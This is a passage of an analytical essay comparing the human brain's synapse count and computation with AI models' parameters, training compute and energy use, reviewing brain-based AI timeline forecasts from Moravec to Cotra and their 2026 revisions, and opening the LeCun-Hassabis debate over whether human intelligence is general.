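The counts of synapses, parameters, words and tokens come from *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), an essay on the future of mathematics. Mordecki calls the comparisons crude, and they are accurate only to within about a factor of ten. The figures for the brain's speed and thirty-year total are the estimates based on counting signals at synapses.

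Today's largest artificial networks have far fewer connections than the brain, whichever estimates one uses. A network with 10¹² parameters has 1% as many connections as a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, and a network with 10¹¹ has 0.01% as many as a brain with 10¹⁵. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, also put today's largest networks at about 10¹² parameters. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish counts for their best models, some of which may be larger, but a model would need 10¹⁴ parameters, a hundred times as many, to reach the bottom of the brain's range.

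### Speed, training and energy

The figure for operations per second depends on what the model is doing. When a model writes, it produces one token at a time and uses its parameters once for each. Many large models switch on only some of their parameters for a given token, and these are the active parameters. Suppose a model has 10¹¹ of them:

1. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs 2 × 10¹¹ operations.
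2. At 50 tokens a second, roughly fifteen times the speed of ordinary speech, the model runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s.

This leaves out the work of relating each new token to the text before it, which grows with the length of the text. The result is a hundredth of the central estimate for the brain. Reading takes more computation per second, because a model can process many tokens of a document at once. A model that reads 50,000 words in ten seconds processes at least 5,000 tokens a second. Under the same assumptions, that takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which matches the central estimate for the brain. The brain estimate also covers seeing, moving and everything else a person does while writing, and nobody knows what share goes to writing.

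For training, the best evidence is a disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. The total covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In the comments there, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest Claude models could have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of them, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for one.

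A rule of thumb gives a similar answer. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters. Training on 10¹³ tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, and about 6 × 10²⁵ for one with 10¹².

These totals are 6 and 60 times the central estimate of the computation a human brain does in thirty years, but below the top of the estimated range. So large models probably use more computation to learn than a person does growing up. Counting evolution as part of human learning would reverse that conclusion.

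Energy use shows the same split between learning and working. If chips perform 10¹² operations per joule, as Sharma assumes, a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses 10¹⁴ joules. A brain running on 20 watts for thirty years uses 2 × 10¹⁰ joules, one five-thousandth as much. But the model that writes at 10¹³ FLOP/s draws about 10 watts for its arithmetic, half of what a brain draws, because it performs far fewer operations than the brain does.

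Today's models have far fewer connections than the brain, but their training compute is within or above the brain's range. They learn from at least ten thousand times as many words as a person does.

### What one working example can prove

Like the old bridge in Carlsmith's comparison, the brain shows that 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections can be enough for human-level intelligence, but not that fewer would fail. Proving that would require ruling out every smaller design, including those nobody has thought of, which no single example can do.

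One small machine that did nearly all cognitive tasks as well as skilled people would refute the claim that machines must match the brain's size to match its abilities. Failures by small machines would not prove the claim, however many there were, because those machines might have had the wrong design, data or training.

Networks with about 10¹² connections can translate well, write working software and prove hard theorems, so these abilities do not require the brain's 10¹⁴. But training those networks took a number of operations in or above the range estimated for the brain, so their abilities are consistent with the view that intelligence needs about 10²⁴ operations of learning.

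Kaplan's data also include cases in which ability rose while the underlying network hardly changed. Pretraining loss measures how well a network predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904. On an index that combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either, with a loss of 0.876, but scores 137, less than o1.

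The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and software rewards the attempts that succeed. This teaches models such as o1 to reason at length before they answer. As a result, o1 needs more training than its base network alone, and more operations per answer. Developers can therefore improve a model's ability by adding computation instead of connections, at least on the kinds of problems in these benchmarks.

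### The argument for 10¹⁵ parameters

Wright and colleagues give the plainest recent version of the argument that today's networks are too small. The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and its neurons behave in much more complicated ways than artificial ones. They write that it is therefore reasonable to suppose that human-level intelligence needs 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. They question whether anyone who knows these facts should expect 10¹² to be enough.

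They do not claim to know the answer. The argument is one of their reasons for developing a new kind of hardware. It would store a network's parameters permanently in the structure of a material such as glass, and compute by passing light through the material. They also expect that if such hardware made huge networks affordable, people would find uses for them, as people have for nearly every earlier increase in computer memory.

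The larger estimates are hard to defend. An estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters requires each synapse to be equivalent to at least a thousand parameters, but the experiments with compact artificial neurons suggest roughly one, which supports an estimate of 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ for the whole brain.

The figure of 10¹⁵ is a count of what the brain has rather than what the work requires, which is also the flaw in the general claim about size. In addition, much of the brain controls the body, and a machine for cognitive tasks doesn't need that part.

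Still, defenders of the size claim can reasonably reply that the tasks models do well happened to need few connections, and that the remaining tasks may need many. If so, even a long list of successes is weak evidence about the tasks that remain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, raises the related possibility that more advanced AI may need much more computing power, and that a large share of useful cognitive work may need these larger models. The reply also fits Paul Christiano's suggestion that the brain does at least some tasks about as efficiently as any system could.

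This could be true if a learner can make up for having fewer connections by seeing more examples, as the figures for data suggest it may. By adulthood, a person has at least 100,000 synapses for every word he or she has met, while a model with 10¹² parameters has one parameter for every ten tokens it has read. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since most human experience is not made of words, but some difference would remain. If extra examples do compensate, 10¹² parameters could be plenty for subjects that have been written about extensively and too few for a job that has to be learned from three examples and brief instructions. This is only a hypothesis, because nobody has trained a network with 10¹⁵ parameters to see whether it learns from less data.

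A weakness of this reply is that, after each success, its defenders can say the task never needed scale and move the claim to the remaining tasks. The claim is testable only if they name those tasks in advance. They would also have to show that better methods fail on those tasks at a fixed size and that larger networks succeed.

Cost may explain why developers haven't run the experiment. Wright and colleagues calculate that 10¹⁸ parameters, at one byte each, would fill about 250 square metres of current flash memory, and that reading them all at a trillion bits a second would take 90 days. Reading 10¹⁵ parameters at that rate would take a little over two hours, so a network of that size that used all its parameters for every token would produce about eleven tokens a day. Developers get around this by spreading a model over many chips that read in parallel and by switching on only some of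 the parameters, but both remedies have limits and cost money. The size of today's networks therefore partly reflects what hardware can run cheaply, and is not good evidence that 10¹² parameters is the best size for a mind.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A developer can also increase scale by running many copies of a model at once. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the fluid speed in these equations become infinite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "*Why would you ruin your career?*" (September 2026).

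OpenAI has not said how much computing power this took, but the earlier example gives a rough idea. Suppose that every agent had 10¹¹ active parameters and wrote 50 tokens a second the whole time:

1. One agent runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, so 10,000 agents run at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
2. That equals the top of the range for one human brain, or a hundred brains at the central estimate of 10¹⁵.
3. There are 316,800 seconds in 88 hours, so the whole effort took about 3 × 10²² operations.
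4. A single brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform that many in about a year.

The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. Using a larger model or reading long documents would raise it, and agents spending time waiting for other programs would lower it. In this example, the search used only about one three-thousandth as much computation as a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

So the system that solved the problem may well have matched a brain in operations per second, even though none of its agents did. This gives some support to the size claim if the whole group counts as the "machine". But then it should be compared with a group of people, since mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, and their work took much more than a year of one brain's activity.

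The group did not match the brain's scale in connections. If the agents were copies of one model, they all shared the same 10¹² or so parameters, because running more copies multiplies the operations but adds no new connections. A hundred mathematicians, by contrast, have perhaps 10¹⁶ separately adjusted synapses among them. The agents could differ only in their instructions, their notes and the text they had produced so far, and that was enough for this problem.

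However, there is a dispute over how much the agents did on their own. Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If the central idea did come from people, the operation count covers only part of the thinking behind the proof. Proofs also suit this approach unusually well because a computer can check each attempt and discard the failures. Running ten thousand copies of a model would help less in a client meeting, where attempts can't be checked and discarded in this way.

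### How fast the necessary computation is falling

If better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, today's training runs reveal little about the minimum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls about sixfold a year. They give each model a single ability score, C, based on many benchmarks, and relate it to training compute, F, with the equation

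C = k log F + b

Here k is how much ability rises with computation, and b represents the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in ability should come from computation. The average k was 0.168. They then found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The computation needed to reach a fixed score therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

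The estimate is uncertain, mostly because of k. The first Llama family implies a fivefold yearly reduction, the second fourfold and the third twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year.

Other estimates are well above and below this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from the later stages of training. For each level of ability, the author fitted a line through the models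 that had reached it with the least computation so far. The computation needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of 60. The author expects a factor of about 20 in the following year and gives an 80% chance that it will be between 2 and 200.

MIRI's figures are for "catch-up" progress, which means reaching a level that another model has already reached. This is easier than getting there first, because the later developer knows the goal is possible and can often train on the earlier model's output.

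In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that claims of rapid progress mix several things. He thinks better learning algorithms have probably made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, a gain of about 30% a year, not counting the adoption of the transformer itself with well-chosen settings. He attributes much of the rest to better data and to tuning software for particular chips. Tuning can only help so much, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time. Its gains can also be counted twice. A company that buys more chips may lose efficiency because they are harder to coordinate, then win it back with better software. That gain may be counted once as extra computing power and again as algorithmic progress.

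Byrnes also argues that the estimate of an 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of its method. Suppose the transformer beats the older design by some factor in a small training run and by ten times that factor in a very large one. As companies move from small runs to large ones, the method records an extra tenfold improvement, although nobody has changed the algorithm. This matters for the size claim because gains that appear only in very large training runs make large machines better but do not show that a small one would be enough. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since their equation assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale and they had too little data to check this.

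Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that this 600 is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from better data. The split is a guess, and Byrnes says that he is not an expert and has never trained a language model. But it shows how a large fall in cost can include only a modest improvement in the learning algorithm.

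These rates make a large difference to how soon a training run of 10²⁶ operations could shrink to 10²⁴, the central estimate for thirty years of a brain, with no loss of ability:

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, learning algorithms only | 1.3 times | 18 years |
| Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 4.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 2.6 years |
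| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9 times | 2.1 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 1.1 years |

Whether a reduction comes from algorithms or data matters little for the size of a machine, so Byrnes's 30% is too low for this purpose even if he is right about its cause. MIRI's figures are probably too high, because they leave out the resources used to build the earlier models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model then does work that once needed the large one. This shows that a small network can hold the ability, but not that it could have acquired it without a larger one to learn from.

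Researchers also disagree about how much of the progress at the frontier comes from better methods. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of ability in recent years, although computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for research. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes instead that the frontier has advanced mainly because developers used more training compute. In its data, computation at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient.

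The disagreement may arise partly because the two sides have access to different evidence. The same analysis found that some developers needed up to 61 times less computation than others for the same ability, so private methods matter a great deal, and Kaplan knows Anthropic's from the inside. But his evidence comes from one company, and computation has played a large role in the wider record, which is a reason not to assume that better methods alone will supply any abilities still missing.

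Developers have kept increasing the computation they use as training has become cheaper, rather than stopping at the smallest model that works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and that if this continued, runs would be roughly 3,000 times as large by 2030. Starting from 10²⁶ operations, that growth would lead to a run of about 3 × 10²⁹, thousands of times the highest of the estimates for thirty years of a human brain.

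## How well have forecasts based on the brain's size done?

For decades, forecasters have tried to predict when human-level machines will arrive. They estimate how much computation the brain does, project how quickly computing will get cheaper, and find the year when a machine of that power becomes affordable. The method assumes that brain-scale hardware is roughly enough and that the software will be ready at about the same time.

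### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec's forecast is the simplest. In an online book chapter, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he multiplied his estimate of the retina's computing power by 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. In his 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s. He also argued that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware.

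The hardware forecast was good. A graphics card that cost about $1,600 in 2022 could do roughly 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second if an instruction counts as one operation. But Moravec's figure covers only running a mind, not training one. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, so a machine doing 10¹⁴ operations per second would have needed 10⁹ seconds, or about thirty years. OpenAI trained it much faster by using thousands of chips at once, which made the system far more expensive than the cheap machine Moravec had in mind.

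Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, made a more ambitious forecast in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed early in the 2010s and $1,000 computers to reach it around 2020, and he predicted that a machine would pass for a person in conversation by 2029. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2011, but $1,000 of graphics hardware in 2020 was still a few hundred times too slow. Many forecasters now consider his 2029 date quite reasonable. However, a predicted date can be right even when part of the hardware forecast behind it is wrong, so an accurate date is weak evidence for the method.

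### Cotra's biological anchors

The most detailed forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, which also commissioned Carlsmith's estimate. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictures economic growth rising from roughly 3% a year to 30%. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its skill, so it differs from human-level general intelligence.

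Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Three of her six estimates start from a neural network about as large as the brain, and use this formula:

Training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does for each second of experience. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for designs less efficient than the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α determine how many training examples a model of that size needs. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

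H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience in one useful example. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to run a business might have to act for a year before anyone could judge the result. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons. The total is roughly 10³¹ operations with a horizon of 32 seconds and about 3 × 10¹³ examples, and her estimate rises to 10³⁸ with a horizon of about a year.

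Her other three anchors work differently:

- **A lifetime of learning.** A brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because models need much more experience than people and babies are born with expectations that evolution gave them. She then discounted totals so low that companies could already have afforded them, which raised the median to 10²⁸.
- **The genome.** Evolution searched for compact genomes that grow into large brains, and engineers might do the same. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, so Cotra assumed that many parameters, but with a horizon of one to 32 years.
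- **All of evolution.** Engineers might have to repeat the whole search. Cotra assumed an average population of 10²¹ tiny worm-like animals, each performing 10⁴ FLOP/s, over the 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons first appeared. The product is 10⁴¹.

| Anchor | Median training compute, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
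| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra then projected spending, chip prices and improvements in methods to estimate when companies could afford each total. She got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

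### Why the dates were too late

Most forecasters now expect human-level AI well before 2052. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander traces most of Cotra's error to her estimate of how quickly training methods would improve. She expected better methods to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI later measured a threefold annual gain. Her projections for spending and chip prices were close. Altogether, she expected effective compute (the amount of computation, adjusted for how efficiently developers use it) to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figures give 10.7-fold. Over six years, effective compute would grow about 2,000-fold at her rate and 1.5 million-fold at Epoch AI's.

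Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a program from 2012 fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Alexander thinks the study was a poor guide because matching the 2012 program was an easy task that left little room for improvement compared with work at the frontier. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

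Tom Davidson's updated 2023 model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into that model, the forecast moved to 2030. The choice of anchor matters much less. Alexander finds that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's estimate. Although the brain was used to set the target, the forecast date depended mostly on how fast effective compute would grow.

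Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra's model for treating important rates as single fixed numbers. The model gave an earlier arrival only a small chance, and using a range of plausible rates would have raised it.

### Can the comparison give a date at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks it is a mistake to base forecasts on the brain's size. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that brains and machines use computation too differently for the brain's computation to show how much a machine needs. By analogy, he says, nobody should have expected human-level AI in the year that engineers could first supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. In his view, the computation needed depends on how well people understand the problem, and a new method could make any estimate based on current ones irrelevant. He therefore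 thought that Cotra's dates told us very little and, separately, that they were too late.

Much of Yudkowsky's essay consists of imaginary conversations. In the first, Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010, a forecast Yudkowsky attributes to Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Other readers of the book say Moravec predicted only that personal computers would match the brain's power in about forty years, or around 2028. If they are right, his record is better than Yudkowsky suggests.

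Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method. But he argues in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method can still put loose limits on when transformative AI will arrive. He reasons that if a very large training run would be enough with known methods, transformative AI should arrive by the time companies can afford that run, and sooner if someone finds a cheaper way.

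This seems right, although the limit is very loose. Cotra gave more than a 20% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2100. Still, her forecast of even odds by 2052 was informative to anyone in 2020 who thought human-level machines were centuries away.

Events so far partly support both Cotra and Yudkowsky. Alexander notes that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and that progress has followed effective compute fairly smoothly, as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late, but the main reason was rapid progress with existing methods.

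### Checking the anchors against 2026

Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations makes a rough test possible. The anchors assume the methods of 2020, so a run from 2026 has to be converted into 2020 terms first. With the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, the conversion is:

1. Six years of sixfold gains multiply to 6⁶, or about 47,000.
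2. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 is therefore worth 10²⁶ × 47,000, or about 5 × 10³⁰ operations with 2020 methods.

This is about 500 times the lifetime anchor, half the short-horizon anchor, 1/600 of the genome anchor and 1/6,000 of the medium-horizon anchor. On Cotra's weights, a run of this size had very roughly a 15% chance of being enough for transformative AI, so the absence of transformative AI in 2026 is little evidence against her anchors as a group.

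However, the result depends heavily on the assumed rate, because any error compounds for six years:

| Assumed yearly gain | Gain over six years | 10²⁶ operations in 2020 terms | Position among the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 5 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Below the lifetime anchor |
| 3 times | 730 | 7 × 10²⁸ | Seven times the lifetime anchor |
| 6 times | 47,000 | 5 × 10³⁰ | Half the short-horizon anchor |
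| 9 times | 530,000 | 5 × 10³¹ | Five times the short-horizon anchor |
| 16 times | 17 million | 2 × 10³³ | Just over half the genome anchor |
| 60 times | 47 billion | 5 × 10³⁶ | Between the medium and long horizons |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of about ten billion. The two highest rates are MIRI's figures for catch-up progress, and there is little reason to think that such gains lasted for six years at the frontier. Even without those rates, the estimates differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

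The totals also don't show that Cotra's brain-sized networks have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, hundreds of times more than today's largest models. She wrote that the lifetime anchor would most plausibly be right if a much smaller model, running at 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP/s and with a similar number of parameters, could learn from examples lasting only a few seconds. She thought a model that small was quite unlikely to be enough, because it would have to be much more efficient than the brain.

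Today's models look a lot like that machine. One with 10¹¹ active parameters, generating text at the pace of ordinary speech, would run at a little under 10¹² FLOP/s, and its training begins with predicting the next word. This counts against the assumption that a system with such wide abilities would need a network of the brain's size. It doesn't prove the lifetime anchor right, because these models have not brought anything like 30% economic growth.

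Alexander believes progress has already ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models now complete tasks that take people hours. This probably doesn't follow, because Cotra's horizon measures how much experience goes into each training example, not how long a task the finished model can do. She allowed that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer ones. If models that learned largely by predicting the next word can do tasks that take people hours, that is evidence for her short-horizon view.

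### From brain size to measured trends

Current forecasts usually extend trends in what AI systems can do, or in how much they speed up research, and don't use the brain's size. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits curves to four measures of ability and finds strong evidence that three have risen faster than a single straight line from 2023 would predict. The acceleration seems to come from models that reason at length before answering.

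The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, shows how much such forecasts can change. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development in 2027. By the end of 2025, the group had moved its date for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.

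The group also changed its evidence. It had been extrapolating time horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems can complete, but nobody knew what length would correspond to an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up multiplier, so that no benefit counts as zero, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles.

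Cotra now uses similar evidence. She works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but did not take part in its November 2026 investigation of Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They found that the abilities of Anthropic's models, measured on an internal index, had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and they attributed most of the current acceleration to AI itself.

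Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would require:

1. Ability depends on training compute as well as methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
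3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace might now take a speed-up of about 10 times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast

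On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their dates much earlier, mainly because of METR's report. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard than human-level general intelligence.

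From METR's findings, they infer that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They used several methods to turn the new estimate into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
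| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI automates at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

Nearly all of these methods rely on data from one company, so they are not independent. Outsiders can't check most of that data. Cotra notes that the published report leaves out more than half of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, and Mother Jones reports that Anthropic removed it to protect its research from competitors.

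Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, according to *Mother Jones*. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems at OpenAI and Google manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, challenges the group's reading of METR's report. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt that AI's help explains most of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI, according to one model.

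He also finds the reported productivity gains implausible. Even a sevenfold speed-up, well below what Anthropic's staff reported, would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The full benefit of AI must be larger, because the comparison is with an older model rather than with no AI.

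Others agree with the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

The forecast that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything depends on a further step, from better AI research to broad expertise, which METR did not study. Computers can score many of the results of AI research, but other occupations may require data that companies can collect only slowly, from the outside world. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slower progress usually disagree about this step, so faster research at Anthropic gives them little reason to change their minds. In the group's model, broad expertise is another milestone that better AI research will reach. Reaching it could take much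 longer if human skills depend on specialised abilities that do not transfer easily from research.

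## Is human intelligence general, or fitted to human-scale problems?

Whether better AI research will lead to broad expertise depends partly on whether human intelligence is one general ability or a collection of abilities fitted to human-scale problems. Two of the best-known AI researchers argued publicly about this in December 2025.

Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner who was then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people are highly specialised and that their apparent generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

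LeCun objects that people judge how general their intelligence is only by the problems they can conceive. In an earlier interview, published as AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he accepted that people are general "to all the things we can imagine", but he thinks those are a tiny part of what is possible. People can't think of the problems they are leaving out, so the ones they can think of always seem to be all there are.

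Hassabis thinks LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universally intelligent system would act well in every environment a computer could simulate. A general one, as Hassabis uses the word, has a design that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He believes human brains and large AI models are both close to general in this sense. He concedes that any real, finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from.

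LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about machines than their exchange suggests. Currin (2024), in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, reports that LeCun thinks human-level machines are possible, though he doubts that language models can get there. Hassabis said in January 2026 that there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade and that it might take one or two more breakthroughs, according to Fortune (2026). By May he thought it possible within five years, The Decoder reported. LeCun calls people who expect it in a year or two deluded. Their dates differ, but LeCun thinks machines can match people even though he believes people are specialised.

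### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

LeCun developed his side of the argument in a February 2026 paper with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They consider two reasons for calling human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, walking and thinking abstractly. The other is that a person can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both reasons are circular, because people based the list of activities on what they themselves do.

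Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player ever, so he represents the limit of what a human brain can learn about the game. Yet a program that plays far better than he does is not particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, and that people as a whole are bad at it. LeCun said on the podcast that this is because exploring many lines of play takes more speed and memory than a brain has.

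The example shows that people are far from the best possible at chess, but a system can be general and still mediocre. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the game. He argues that nobody is born knowing chess or with a gift that evolved for it, so someone who plays well must have learned it with an ability that could have served for many other things. A chess program's skill is not evidence of such an ability, because the intelligence involved was its programmers'.

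Hassabis made a similar reply. He finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These inventions are the best evidence that human intelligence isn't very narrowly specialised, because a mind with only separate tools for ancestral problems couldn't design a jet engine. But the 747 took thousands of engineers and centuries of written physics, so some of the range that impresses Hassabis belongs to groups and their records rather than to any one brain.

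Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people adapt extremely well, but only to tasks within the range that evolution favoured. This claim is hard to test unless they state the range in advance. Otherwise, a defender could call mathematics an extension of language, or engineering an extension of toolmaking, and count almost any human success as within the range.

### Learning anything, given enough time

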